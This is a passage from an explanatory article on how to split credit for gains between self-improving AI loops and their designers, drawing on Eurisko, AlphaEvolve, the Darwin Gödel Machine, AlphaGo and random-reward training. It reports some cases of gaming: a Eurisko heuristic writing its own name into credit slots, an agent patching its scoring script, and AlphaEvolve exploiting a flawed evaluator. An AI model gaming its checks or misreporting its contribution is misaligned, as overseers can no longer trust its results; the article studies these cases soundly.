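# Attributing Improvement Between a Self-Improving AI System and Its Designers

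## What does it mean to split credit between a self-improvement loop and its designers?

A self-improvement loop is a process that repeatedly proposes changes to a system, tests them, and builds on the ones it keeps. The system can be a computer program, the written instructions (the prompt) given to a language model, or the model itself. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, sort current loops by what they change. Some update a model's parameters. Others leave the model unchanged and edit its scaffold, meaning the prompts, memory, tools and control code around it.

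Attribution means working out how much of an improvement came from the loop and how much from what people built into it. Every loop has some of these designer inputs. People write the program it starts from, choose the test that decides what counts as better, set the budget, and often add hints. The split matters in practice. If a loop works mainly because good engineers set it up well, running more loops without more engineers will not achieve much. If most of the improvement comes from the loop itself, more computing power may be enough.

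### Eurisko and the 60/40 split

An early attempt to put a number on the split, from 1983, involved Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat, then at Stanford. Eurisko was meant to discover new rules of thumb in whatever field Lenat described to it. In July 1981 it designed the fleet that won the national tournament of Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, a war game with more than a hundred pages of rules in which each player spends an imaginary trillion credits on spaceships. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and a new Eurisko fleet won again.

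Lenat (1983), in *EURISKO*, described how the program designed its winning fleet. Lenat supplied a starting fleet of twenty large ships, each with one huge gun, and a set of mutation operators that altered the number of ships, their size or their weapons. The program simulated a battle between two fleets, isolated the differences between winner and loser, and turned those differences into design rules for the next round. The mutations were random at first, but the rules then began to steer them towards more ships, smaller ships and thicker armour. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, puts the total at some 10,000 battles of 2 to 30 minutes each. The winning fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and covered in small weapons. It also had one tiny ship that almost nothing could hit, an idea that came from a simulated battle in which the only survivor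 on one side was a lifeboat that the enemy kept missing.

That fleet was very different from the twenty big ships that Lenat had supplied as a starting point, which counts in the program's favour. Most human entrants brought something close to those twenty ships, and the game's own designers had concluded from a mathematical model that about twenty very large ships was the best design.

Lenat contributed a lot too. He typed in 146 concepts by hand, from Armor to MesonGun, and supplied the starting fleet. After every 12 hours or so of machine time, he read through the results, weeded out heuristics he judged invalid and rewarded those he liked. For these reasons he split the credit for the victory "about 60/40% Lenat/Eurisko", though he thought it mattered more that neither would have won without the other.

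Lenat gave no method for the ratio. He stated it right after describing the morning culling, so the 60 may cover only the culling, or it may also include the concepts and the starting fleet. He reports no comparison run in which he left the heuristics alone. He also says the flaws he caught would have wasted "inordinate amounts of time" before Eurisko corrected them, which suggests that the program would eventually have succeeded without him. If so, the size of his share depends on how many hours were left before the tournament.

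Eurisko kept a record of authorship. Every concept had a slot labeled MyCreator, which held the name of the person or heuristic that had made the concept. Johnson reports that all the slots held Lenat's name at the start, and that more and more of them held the names of heuristics as the program ran. Counting the names would show what share of the concepts each creator had made, but not how much any concept mattered. The record was also easy to corrupt. One mutant heuristic did nothing except find the concepts with the highest scores and write its own name into their MyCreator slots.

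Later judgements lean towards crediting Lenat. In their survey, Ren and colleagues hold that Eurisko's success depended heavily on its user as an external source of evaluation, citing 1987 work by Jürgen Schmidhuber, who co-wrote the survey. Outsiders could not check this because Lenat kept the code private during his lifetime, and copies surfaced in public archives only in 2023. A forum post, *Replicating Douglas Lenat’s Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques*, proposed working without the code by testing whether ordinary published methods could win the same game.

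### The parts of a loop

Modern loops mostly use a language model in place of Eurisko's hand-coded operators, but their structure has changed little. *SPLICE* (2026), a paper on improving prompts, finds the same "propose–score–retain skeleton" in systems such as FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, which evolve computer programs. *Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the loop into seven operations: select a version to modify, run it, analyse what happened, mutate it, validate the result, decide whether to admit it, and record the outcome.

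It helps, when assigning credit, to divide a loop into the parts a person could supply or withhold. AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI, is a good modern example. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had one research agent (a language model plus the code that lets it run experiments) rewrite the code of another. Each rewritten agent then worked on a fixed set of AI research tasks and was graded by its average score on hidden data. A rewrite was kept only if it beat the best grade so far.

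| Part of the loop | Eurisko | AIDE² | Can the AIDE² loop change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting program: the version the loop begins from | Twenty large ships and 146 hand-typed concepts | A pared-down version of an older Weco agent | Yes, this is what it rewrites |
| Search space: the candidates that the setup allows | Fleets that are legal under the game's rules | Rewrites of the agent's code, with the language model fixed | No |
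| Proposer: whatever suggests the next change | Mutation operators and accumulated design rules | Weco's production agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7 | No |
| Evaluator: the test that grades a candidate | Simulated battles, and Lenat each morning | Average score on hidden data from three families of tasks | Not by design |
| Selection rule: what the loop builds on next | The winning design, with some rivals kept at a lower rating | The best-graded agent so far | No |
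| Budget | About 1,300 processor hours by 1983 | A fixed sum in dollars per task, and 99 proposed rewrites | No |

Over eight days AIDE² accepted seven rewrites, and the grade of its best agent rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own production agent, the product of two years of human work, scored 0.749 on the same scale. The production agent also proposed the rewrites throughout the run, so the engineers' work contributed to both scores, and the 0.029 difference does not show that the loop beat the engineers.

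The fixed dollar budget meant that no candidate could earn a higher grade by spending more. The separation between the agent and its evaluator was less secure. On one task, a single failed test case made the scoring script crash on all of them, and the final agent included a small patch that prevented this. Srikanth and colleagues present the patch as a repair, which seems fair, but any points it recovered came from a change to the scoring and are little evidence of the agent's skill at research. They also acknowledge that it is unclear which components of the final agent drive its performance.

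Some designers let the loop change more of the system. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts the proposer inside the program that the loop may edit, so the system can change how it generates its own edits. But the tasks, the language model and the evaluation protocol stayed fixed. The rule for choosing which version to modify was also fixed in the main experiments, as it was in the earlier, related *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025).

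People keep control of the evaluator longest. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, defines self-improvement so that "better" always means better according to some evaluator. Nearly all the surveyed papers study "human-on-the-loop" systems, in which an automatic signal drives the changes while people audit the outcomes and decide what to deploy. So an experiment on "the loop alone" almost always still involves people. It compares a loop that received a particular input with one that did not, and both use a human-made test and budget.

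### Why the shares do not add up

Once one input is singled out, the split looks like simple subtraction. An invented example shows why it isn't. A coding agent takes a test worth 100 points. An engineer can give it a page of expert advice, and a loop can spend a night rewriting its prompts and tools. Someone runs all four combinations:

| | Without the loop | With the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Without expert input | 20 | 25 |
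| With expert input | 30 | 50 |

Together, the advice and the loop raise the score from 20 to 50, a gain of 30 points. Removing the loop from the full system lowers the score from 50 to 30, so the loop's share is 20 points. Removing the advice instead lowers it to 25, so the advice's share is 25 points. The two shares sum to 45 points, 50% more than the gain they are supposed to divide.

We can also work in the opposite direction, adding the advice and the loop separately to the bare agent. The advice raises the score from 20 to 30, a gain of 10 points, and the loop raises it from 20 to 25, a gain of 5. These sum to 15 points, which leaves half the total gain unattributed.

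Nobody has made an arithmetical mistake. The missing piece is interaction, the part of a joint gain that appears only when both factors are present:

interaction = 50 − 30 − 25 + 20 = 15

The full gain of 30 points consists of 10 from the advice alone, 5 from the loop alone and 15 from combining them. Removing either part loses the 15, so summing the losses from removing each part counts it twice, while summing the gains from adding each part alone leaves it out. The extra points might arise because the advice names three tools worth trying and only a loop would test them thoroughly, while a loop without the advice wastes time on dead ends. The combined score is also higher than multiplying the separate effects would predict. The advice alone multiplies the score by 1.5 and the loop alone by 1.25, which together would bring it to 37.5, well short of 50.

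The loop accounts for 20 points of a 30-point gain if we measure how much the score drops when we remove it, but only 5 if we measure how much it adds to the bare agent. Both figures are correct, so a person who wants to make the loop look powerful will report the first, and a sceptic will report the second.

Lenat's remark that neither he nor Eurisko could have won alone describes the extreme case, in which the entire win comes from their interaction. If a tournament win scores 1 and anything else scores 0, the two together score 1, while either one alone, or neither, scores 0. Removing either one therefore loses the whole win. These scores give no reason to prefer a 60/40 split to a 40/60 one, so the ratio must rest on something else, perhaps hours, effort or a sense of whose ideas mattered more.

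Interaction can also be negative, when the loop and the human input do the same job. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) reports a case that comes close, in which a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, rewrote its own instructions for a benchmark called TREC. The loop gained 37 to 39 points when it started from a one-sentence instruction. When it started from a competent instruction, only 5% of the rewrites were improvements, and even loops that scored candidates on 256 items gained only 4.3 points on held-out questions. The competent instruction came from one of the loop's earlier runs, so this doesn't directly measure human input, but the arithmetic would be the same if a person had written it. A designer who starts the loop from a poor instruction will therefore see a larger gain.

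Changes within a loop can also interact. Wang and colleagues found that specific edits to an agent usually helped more than generic reminders, but that the value of these edits could change when several were combined. Adding up the measured benefit of each accepted change is therefore no more reliable than adding up the shares of the loop and its designers.

### Four counterfactual questions

Each way of assigning credit compares what happened with an alternative that did not happen. Researchers use different alternatives to answer four different questions.

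- What would the system lose without a given part? This is the removal in the example, and it works on either side. An input ablation takes away something that people supplied and keeps the loop running; a loop ablation freezes part of the loop and keeps the designer inputs. For Eurisko, one such test would be a rerun without the morning culling.

- What would blind sampling have reached? A loop builds each attempt on earlier ones, and the rival is a process that draws independent attempts on the same budget and keeps the best. If that process also scored 50 in the example, the loop's 20 points would belong to the proposer and the evaluator, and building on earlier attempts would have added nothing. Lenat argued that random search stood little chance in Traveller, where a ship had about 50 parameters with some ten values each, which makes around 10<sup>50</sup> designs for a single ship.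 He had a point, though Eurisko started from a decent fleet, and random changes to that fleet would have been a tougher rival than random fleets.

- How much information did people put in? A hint is worth more the more possibilities it rules out. Suppose Lenat had told the program the right value of one ten-valued parameter. Blind sampling would then have been ten times likelier to find the right design, and the base-2 logarithm of ten makes the hint worth about 3.3 bits. This quantity, active information, measures what the designers contributed without any reference to points on a test.

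- How should a joint gain be divided? Experiments can establish that the interaction in the example is 15 points, but no further experiment will show whose points they are. That takes a rule, and the choice of rule needs its own defence. The best-known candidate, the Shapley value, averages each contributor's effect over every order in which the contributors could have joined, which for two contributors means cutting the interaction in half.

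## What happens to the gain when a human input is taken away?

The most direct way to find out what a designer input contributes is to run the loop without it. This is the input ablation, which takes its name from the surgical removal of tissue, and it goes like this:

1. List everything people put into the loop, from the starting program to the budget.
2. Pick one item and choose a neutral replacement, something that fills the same slot without carrying the same knowledge. For a page of expert advice, the replacement might be a bare description of the task.
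3. Keep the language model, the budget, the evaluator and every other setting as they were.
4. Run both versions several times, because a loop built on a language model produces a different result on each run.
5. Compare the results.

The drop in performance measures how much the input contributed in that particular set-up, including any interaction with the parts that stayed in place, like the 15 points in the invented example above.

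### A prompt without the expert advice

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, ran this test on ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system that evolves computer programs much as AlphaEvolve does. The task was to pack 26 circles of any size into a 1-by-1 square and make the sum of their radii as large as possible. The best known total was about 2.635.

ShinkaEvolve's default prompt for this problem contains a lot of expert knowledge. It gives 2.635 as the result to beat, warns that a plain hexagonal pattern may not be the best, recommends larger circles in the centre and smaller ones at the edges, and points to specific optimisation routines in a standard Python library. Gideoni and colleagues replaced it with a minimal prompt that described the task and the required output format and included code for checking whether a packing is valid. They kept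 everything else the same, including ShinkaEvolve's usual starting program. The system reached the known bound in all three runs with the expert prompt and in one of three with the minimal prompt.

This is weaker evidence than it looks. If the prompt made no difference and four of the six runs were going to succeed anyway, all three expert runs would still be among the successes one time in five. Six runs of each kind with the same success rates would have reduced that chance to about 3%. The sample is small because the runs are expensive. Gideoni and colleagues put the combined price of one ShinkaEvolve run and the two simpler methods they tested at over $70 per problem.

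If the difference is real, the advice mainly made success more reliable, since one run found the bound without it. The advice would then have added nothing to the best result reached, but it would have greatly reduced the number of attempts needed, because a method that succeeds a third of the time needs three attempts on average. Gideoni and colleagues conclude that two systems should receive the same prompt before anyone compares them, or the better-advised one will seem more efficient than it is.

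The value of the advice also depended on which system received it. Gideoni and colleagues gave the expert prompt to their two simpler search methods, and both got worse, one falling from 2.632 to 2.626 and the other from 2.636 to 2.621. They suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote the prompt by watching the system fail and adding an instruction against each mistake. Such advice suits that system but may distract one that makes different mistakes. In an earlier version of the work, a different aid (a function that computes the largest possible radii exactly) did help the simpler method, which then matched ShinkaEvolve's result.

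### Hints for AlphaEvolve

The expert prompt for circle packing combined a target value, several geometric hints and a choice of tools, so the ablation cannot show which of them mattered. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and colleagues (2025) tried some hints one at a time. They ran Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and in a few cases reported results both with and without help.

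| Problem | Hint | Without the hint | With the hint | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nikodym sets in a plane of q × q points (smaller is better) | The size that is achievable | q<sup>2</sup> minus a multiple of q log q | q<sup>2</sup> − q<sup>3/2</sup>, up to a multiple of q log q | The same |
| Sign sequences of discrepancy 2 (longer is better) | Try a roughly multiplicative function | 200 | 380 | 1,160 |
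| Hardy–Littlewood constant, general constructions (higher is better) | A construction from the literature | 1.5 | About 1.533 | About 1.5675 |

The first row is the most surprising. A Nikodym set is a set of points such that every point in the plane lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set, and mathematicians want the smallest one. In the hint, the team told AlphaEvolve only that a set of a certain size was possible, not how to build one, and it immediately began finding much smaller sets. When q is 10,201, the q<sup>3/2</sup> in the formula is about a million points, while q log q is about 94,000. A target value alone can therefore be a substantial human input, and the circle-packing prompt also contained one.

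In the second row, the task is to write a long sequence of +1s and −1s in which, for every d, the running total of every d-th term stays between −2 and 2. The hint was to choose signs so that the sign at position nm is the product of the signs at n and m whenever n and m have no common factors. Sequences that follow this rule exactly can only reach a length of 344. AlphaEvolve's sequence was slightly longer than that, but only a third of the optimal length.

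Georgiev and colleagues write that AlphaEvolve always did much better when a subject expert used it, and that insightful advice in the prompt almost always improved results significantly. They give no numbers for either claim. Experts probably also help by writing better evaluators and recognising dead ends sooner. The three hints in the table came from people who already knew the answer or something close to it, whereas an expert working on an open problem has to guess, and some guesses will be wrong.

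They also report successes without hints. AlphaEvolve beat a published arrangement of overlapping triangles within 5 to 10 steps, which took about one to two hours, and raised the lower bound on a constant about sums and differences of integers from 1.0598 to 1.1219. In another case, the team suggested that the answer would be nearly symmetrical, with most points near the edges. AlphaEvolve then found 112 points on a 64 × 64 grid with no three forming an isosceles triangle, a configuration that earlier researchers had sought for months. The team reported no run without the advice, so we can't tell how much it contributed.

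Sometimes withholding a hint makes no difference because the language model learned the same thing in its original training. The team tested AlphaEvolve on the Hausdorff–Young inequality, whose best case is a bell curve, using prompts with differing amounts of context. AlphaEvolve proposed the bell curve immediately or within two steps every time. An ablation here would suggest that human knowledge contributed nothing, even though the model had learned that knowledge from its training data.

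One way to limit the model's use of prior knowledge is to disguise the problem. For a task related to the distribution of prime numbers, the team asked for a function that would maximise a hidden score and said only that it involved number theory. AlphaEvolve still identified the Möbius function, a standard tool in the field, as important. It reached 0.938, against 0.9926 for the best bound that mathematicians have obtained by the same method. This test doesn't cleanly measure what the loop can do without prior knowledge, because the model plainly still had some.

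### Changing the search space

A hint influences which candidates the loop tries first, while the search space determines which candidates it can try at all. Gideoni and colleagues tested the search space on the uncertainty inequality, a problem about functions and their Fourier transforms, which describe functions as mixtures of waves. For a function f, let A(f) be the distance from zero beyond which f never goes negative. If both f and its transform start at or below zero, the product of their distances cannot be smaller than some constant C. Finding a suitable function proves an upper bound on C, and a smaller upper bound is better.

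There are infinitely many functions, so people have to narrow the choice. In the version AlphaEvolve used, the candidate is a bell curve multiplied by a combination of four particular polynomials, and the computer only picks the coefficients. Mathematicians had already reached 0.3523 this way. AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simpler methods all reached 0.3521.

Gideoni and colleagues then changed the formulation by hand. They rescaled the polynomials, because the original scaling caused numerical errors at higher orders, and increased the number of terms from four to eight. With the same $20 budget each as before, ShinkaEvolve and the two simpler methods all found a bound of 0.3482. The new formulation improved the bound by 0.0039, about twenty times as much as all the searching under the old one.

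They also did the reverse, shrinking the search space of three other problems. With circle radii capped at 0.1, all three methods stopped at 2.514 on the packing problem, well below the usual 2.64. The other two restrictions had a similar effect. On these problems, at least, the people who wrote the formulation set the limit on the score, and the choice of search method hardly changed it.

The 0.3482 figure is not a record, and the better results strengthen the point. Georgiev and colleagues had earlier used a formulation from the literature in which the computer picks the points where the polynomial touches zero without crossing it:

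| Formulation | Bound before automated search | Bound after it |
|---|---|---|
| Four polynomial terms | 0.3523 | 0.3521 |
| Eight rescaled terms | – | 0.3482 |
| Six touching points | 0.32831 | 0.32831 |
| Twelve touching points | – | 0.3216 |

Here, too, people chose the type of function and the number of points, and the improvement came as they allowed more points. Other mathematicians had already announced a better bound, 0.3102, and because of their work, Georgiev and colleagues suspect that the best function is not of this type. If so, searching within these formulations would not find it.

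In this experiment, Gideoni and colleagues replaced a human input with a better one rather than removing it, and they credited the difference to the formulation. A search still had to find the eight coefficients in the new formulation. The comparison therefore shows that the choice among these search methods mattered little, not that search itself mattered little.

### Faster search, same result

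A loop usually picks its winners with a quick, noisy test, and an ablation that relies on the same test can mislead. In *EvoRank*, Patel and Patel (2026) built a loop that designs software for ranking hotel search results, using public Expedia data. The loop scored candidates on a small set of searches. Patel and Patel then rescored the winners on about 60,000 searches that were not used for selection.

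In the first campaign, the language model could rewrite only the training objective, the formula that determines which ranking mistakes the software learns to correct. Patel and Patel ran it with and without expert knowledge in the prompt, and measured how many steps each run took to match the best score from a random search with an equal budget. Runs without the knowledge took 7 to 23 steps. Two of the three runs with it took 1 to 3 steps, and the third never matched the score. The runs with expert knowledge also ended with a better set of trade-offs between relevance, bookings and revenue.

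On the held-out searches, the advantage disappeared. The campaign's final selections gained between 0.0004 and 0.0014 on a ranking score that runs from 0 to 1, while the noise in the loop's own test was around 0.007 to 0.009. The loop had mostly been selecting candidates that scored well by chance, and the expert knowledge had helped it find them sooner. Anyone running an ablation with only the loop's own scores would have concluded that the knowledge was valuable. The held-out scores suggest that it made no real difference, and the reason is that the search space contained almost no real improvement to find.

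In the second campaign, the model could rewrite the whole pipeline, including the features computed from the data and the choice of models. This time the gains held up, and all three runs beat a carefully tuned conventional system on relevance, the best by 0.0057.

Expert knowledge may well have mattered more here. The prompt included lessons from the winners of a 2013 competition on the same data. It also said that two kinds of feature had shown promise in a preliminary test: a hotel's rank within its own search results, and counts of how often a property or destination appears. All three runs used both kinds. Patel and Patel acknowledge that the prompt was partly responsible, but they tested removing the expert knowledge only in the first campaign. When they trained on the full dataset, the discovered features accounted for 0.0043 of the 0.0075 improvement. Some of these features were the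 loop's own ideas, such as adjusting prices within each search, so the prompt's share is between zero and 0.0043, plus whatever it contributed to the other components.

### Removing human knowledge from Go programs

In the best-known case, DeepMind built a series of board-game programs between 2016 and 2019 that improved by playing against themselves. Each new program did without some human input that the previous one had used.

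| Program | What people no longer supplied | What they still supplied |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | – | Positions from human games, hand-written Go features, the rules |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Human games and most Go features | The rules, the symmetries of the board, the search method |
| AlphaZero (2017) | The board's symmetries and settings specific to Go | The rules of each game, the search method |
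| MuZero (2019) | The rules, for use in planning ahead | The legal moves in the actual position, who won, the search method |

AlphaGo first learned to imitate human moves from 30 million recorded positions. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. AlphaGo Zero started from random play. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee.

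The 100–0 result reflects both the removal of the human games and DeepMind's redesign of the neural network, so it does not by itself show that the human games had been holding the program back. In DeepMind's own tests, a newer type of network added more than 600 points of playing strength on the Elo scale, and merging two separate networks into one added about 600 more. A lead of 600 points means winning about 97% of games.

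The same paper also contains a much cleaner test, in which only one input differed. The researchers trained the same network design on human games and compared it with the self-play version. The network trained on human games was stronger at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-play version overtook it in playing strength within the first 24 hours of training. Removing the human games led to a stronger player, given enough computing power.

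Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, disputed DeepMind's claim that such programs learned from a blank slate in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018). He pointed out that the programmers had built in the tree search, which explores possible sequences of moves, instead of having the programs learn it from data. They had also chosen a type of network designed to recognise a pattern wherever it appears on a board. He concluded from the results that AI researchers should pay more attention to built-in structure.

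MuZero, which came out after Marcus's paper, answers part of his objection. It learned its own model of how a game proceeds and matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi without using the rules in its planning. But like every program in the series, it kept the tree search. In a separate test, DeepMind's researchers had found that AlphaGo Zero reached an Elo rating of about 5,185 with the search and about 3,055 when the network picked its moves without looking ahead. The search contributed to the lower rating too, because the network had learned from games played with it. Marcus's criticism applies to input ablations in general. They measure only the inputs that someone thought to list and remove, so they miss the effect of a design choice that every version shares.

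### When the rewards are random

A reward can also be a human input. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model writes several answers to each question, and a program scores each one 1 or 0 by checking it against an answer key that people supply. Training then makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, with rewards based either on an answer key or on a coin flip. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, correct rewards raised the model's score by 29.1 percentage points and random rewards raised it by 21.4. Simple subtraction would attribute under 8 points to the answer key and almost three-quarters of the gain to something else.

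Random rewards contain no information about which answers are good, so any gain from training on them must come from something else. Group Relative Policy Optimization, a common training method, compares each answer's reward with the average for its group, then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely. If a coin flip determines each reward, a good answer has the same chance as a bad one of landing above the average, so these increases and decreases cancel out over many questions.

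In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), a second team repeated the experiment and again saw gains for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. With Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, a general-purpose model from Meta, random rewards did little or made it worse. The team found evidence that Qwen2.5 had seen benchmark problems during its original training, so they generated new arithmetic problems to rule out memorization. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a later study of random-reward training, reports that correct rewards produced sustained gains on these new problems, while random and incorrect rewards did not.

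*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the memorised answers inside the model. It traces the effect to particular layers of the network and argues that training on false rewards switches the model from reasoning to recall there. Part of its evidence assumes that any question the model got wrong before training and right afterwards had leaked into its training data, but an answer can also change for other reasons.

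*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) offers a different explanation. Part of the training method limits how far one update can move the model. With random rewards, these limited updates mainly change the model's entropy, meaning how widely it spreads probability over possible answers. A model that already leans towards the right answer could score higher by giving that answer more often. The researchers also believe that their training questions were not among those used to build Qwen2.5-Math. Both explanations could be true, since a model with lower entropy would also produce a memorised answer more consistently. The test with new arithmetic problems is the strongest evidence so far, and it suggests that memorisation accounts for at least a large part of the gain.

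If memory is the main cause, the 21.4 points came mainly from the training loop making the model better at using problems and solutions that people had written and that were already in its training data. In that case, the 21.4 points do not measure what the loop achieved without human help.

The result also depends on the choice of neutral replacement. A coin flip carries no information about which answers are right, and neither does a reward of 1 for every answer. The coin flip gives a gain of 21 points, but identical rewards would give a gain of about zero, because no answer would be above its group's average and the method would have nothing to reinforce. *Reasoning or Memorization?* also used false signals that are not neutral, such as rewarding wrong answers and penalising right ones. Someone has to decide which of these replacements counts as taking the answer key away, and that decision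 changes the share of the gain credited to the answer key.

### The input that has to stay

An evaluator both steers a loop and measures how well it did. When the researchers used random rewards, they removed the signal that steered the training but still measured the result against the correct answers in MATH-500. MuZero's designers likewise removed the rules but kept the record of who had won. Researchers can remove the steering signal as long as they keep a separate test, because without either they have no result to compare.

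Researchers can weaken or strengthen an evaluator and measure the effect on a separate test. In their first campaign, Patel and Patel increased the number of searches used to score candidates from 1,600 to 6,000. This halved the noise and tripled the gain that survived on held-out data. It was the only change in that campaign that affected the final result; the others included expert knowledge and more detailed feedback.

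Many loops in mathematics have no separate test, because the score is the goal. Georgiev and colleagues ran into this with a problem that asks for the smallest possible number of triangles in a network at each density of connections. AlphaEvolve had to produce 100 networks, which the team plotted as points and joined with straight lines. The score was the area under the lines, and smaller was better. But the true boundary bulges upward between some of its points, so a straight line can pass through values that no network can have. AlphaEvolve placed its points to exploit this and obtained an area smaller than the proven optimum. The team noticed only because the answer was already known. They then replaced the straight lines with mathematically valid bounds, and the search settled on the correct curve, but a comparison of scores alone would have favored the faulty evaluator.

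## What happens when part of the loop is frozen?

In a loop ablation, the researcher keeps everything that people supplied and freezes or removes one mechanism of the loop, such as its store of earlier versions. Each variant of the system tested is called an arm, as in a medical trial. As with an input ablation, any drop in the score measures what the mechanism contributed in that set-up.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

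The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) is a coding agent that rewrites its own code. It is named after the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that changes itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are infeasible for real software, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) replaces them with tests on programming tasks.

The starting agent consists of a language model, which never changes, and two tools. One runs shell commands. The other views and edits only whole files, so the agent has to overwrite an entire file to change a single line. Zhang and colleagues kept the agent this simple so that any self-improvement would be easy to see.

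The system then runs for 80 iterations, each of which produces one new agent:

1. A selection rule picks a parent from the archive, the store of earlier agents.
2. A second language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent carries out the proposal by editing a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks. If it does well enough, it attempts 50 more, and on one of the two benchmarks the strongest agents go on to a total of 200.
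5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real issues from Python projects on GitHub, the best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which has shorter exercises in six programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that the loop used, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The starting agent scored about the same on both sets, so the 50 tasks were not unusually easy. The larger gain on them probably includes some luck, since the winner was the best of 80 candidates.

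Many of the improvements were sensible engineering. The DGM added ways to view selected lines and replace a single string of text, and it learned to try again when its solution was empty or changed only the test files. The loop roughly caught up with the best human-built open-source agent that the benchmark's organisers had verified, which scored 51.0% on the same 200 SWE-bench tasks with the same language model.

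### Freezing the modifier or removing the archive

Zhang and colleagues compared the DGM with two main controls. In one, the starting agent makes every edit, as in the earlier system ADAS. The other has no archive, and each new agent replaces the last one as long as it can still edit code. They also ran a greedy version that keeps the archive but always picks the highest-scoring agent as the parent.

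| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Greedy choice of parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

The arm with the fixed modifier still gained 19 of the 30 points on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 on Polyglot, so most of the improvement came from a loop whose ability to make improvements never changed. Full self-modification, in which each agent edits itself with the skills and tools it has acquired, accounts for the remaining 11 and 10 points.

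As in the invented example, the losses add up to more than the gain. Freezing the modifier lowers the SWE-bench score by 11 points and removing the archive lowers it by 27, a total of 38 points against a gain of 30. Measuring the interaction would take one more arm, with a frozen modifier and no archive, which the comparison does not include.

The 27-point loss also depends on what replaced the archive. Without an archive, the system always builds on its latest agent, so one bad rewrite damages everything after it. The greedy version can return to its best agent, which recovers 16.7 of the 27 points. Most of the loss therefore came from being unable to undo a mistake. The other 10.3 points better measure the benefit Zhang and colleagues wanted from the archive, the freedom to build on agents that look mediocre at the time. The DGM's best SWE-bench agent did descend from two rewrites, at iterations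 4 and 56, that had lowered the score.

The evidence is thin in that Zhang and colleagues show only one SWE-bench run for each of the two main controls. They report repeated runs only for the full DGM on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The fixed-modifier arm's 28.0% is well below that range, but we don't know how much that arm would vary from run to run. On 50 tasks, the difference between 38% and 28% is only five tasks.

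### Same number of attempts, different budgets

All the arms ran for 80 iterations, but Zhang and colleagues estimate that one SWE-bench run of the full DGM cost about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 for a run of either main control.

The full DGM probably cost more partly because it produced more agents worth testing. About 51% of its new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% in each control, so 80 iterations produced 41 working agents rather than 26. Testing one agent on 60 tasks costs about $350, so if every working agent was tested on all 60, the extra 15 would account for about $5,250 of the $12,000 difference. Better agents also tend to cost more to run, although Zhang and colleagues found only a loose relationship.

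With $22,000 to spend, the fixed-modifier arm could have run for roughly 176 iterations instead of 80. The extra iterations might not have helped much, because its progress slowed early. Zhang and colleagues argue that a method that keeps improving is worth a higher price than one that stalls. This is reasonable if the cheaper method has stalled, but no arm ran long enough on the larger budget to test whether it had.

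Whether to compare the arms at equal iterations or equal spending depends on the question. Equal iterations give each arm the same number of chances to propose a change, which suits a question about the quality of the proposals. Equal spending suits a person deciding how to use $22,000. The self-modifying version's 11-point advantage was measured at equal iterations, so it doesn't show which version is better for the same money.

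### Inputs that every arm shares

Comparing the arms of an experiment doesn't measure the contribution of an input they all share, such as the tree search in DeepMind's Go programs. In the DGM, the shared inputs include a lot of human work: the benchmark, the choice of language model, the simple starting agent, the rule for admitting agents to the archive and the instructions for o1.

These instructions describe how the agent's code is organised, recommend tools that would work on any project, and warn against a kind of loop that could leave the agent stuck. They also give o1 the official tests for the task the agent failed, which the agent never sees. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs by hand and found no sign that the loop had copied answers from those tests. Still, every proposed improvement passed through a step that people had designed, and none of the reported arms removes it.

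The rule for choosing parents is another human contribution. It gives each agent a weight based on its score and its number of working children:

weight = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−10(score − 0.5)</sup>) × 1 / (1 + children)

An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the total for the archive. An agent that scores 50% and already has nine working children gets a weight of 0.05, about the same as an untried agent that scores 20%. The rule therefore spreads the search across many lines of descent. People also wrote the different rules used in the greedy arm and the arm without an archive. These experiments can therefore show that one human rule works better than another, but not how well the loop would do at finding its own.

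A later experiment suggests how much a shared input can matter. In their work on hyperagents, which put the modifier inside the editable program, Zhang and colleagues also tried the original DGM on two tasks other than coding. In paper review, an agent reads a machine-learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In robot reward design, an agent writes the scoring formula used to train a simulated four-legged robot. During the loop, agents wrote formulas for walking, but in the final test they had to write one that makes the robot raise its body as high as possible.

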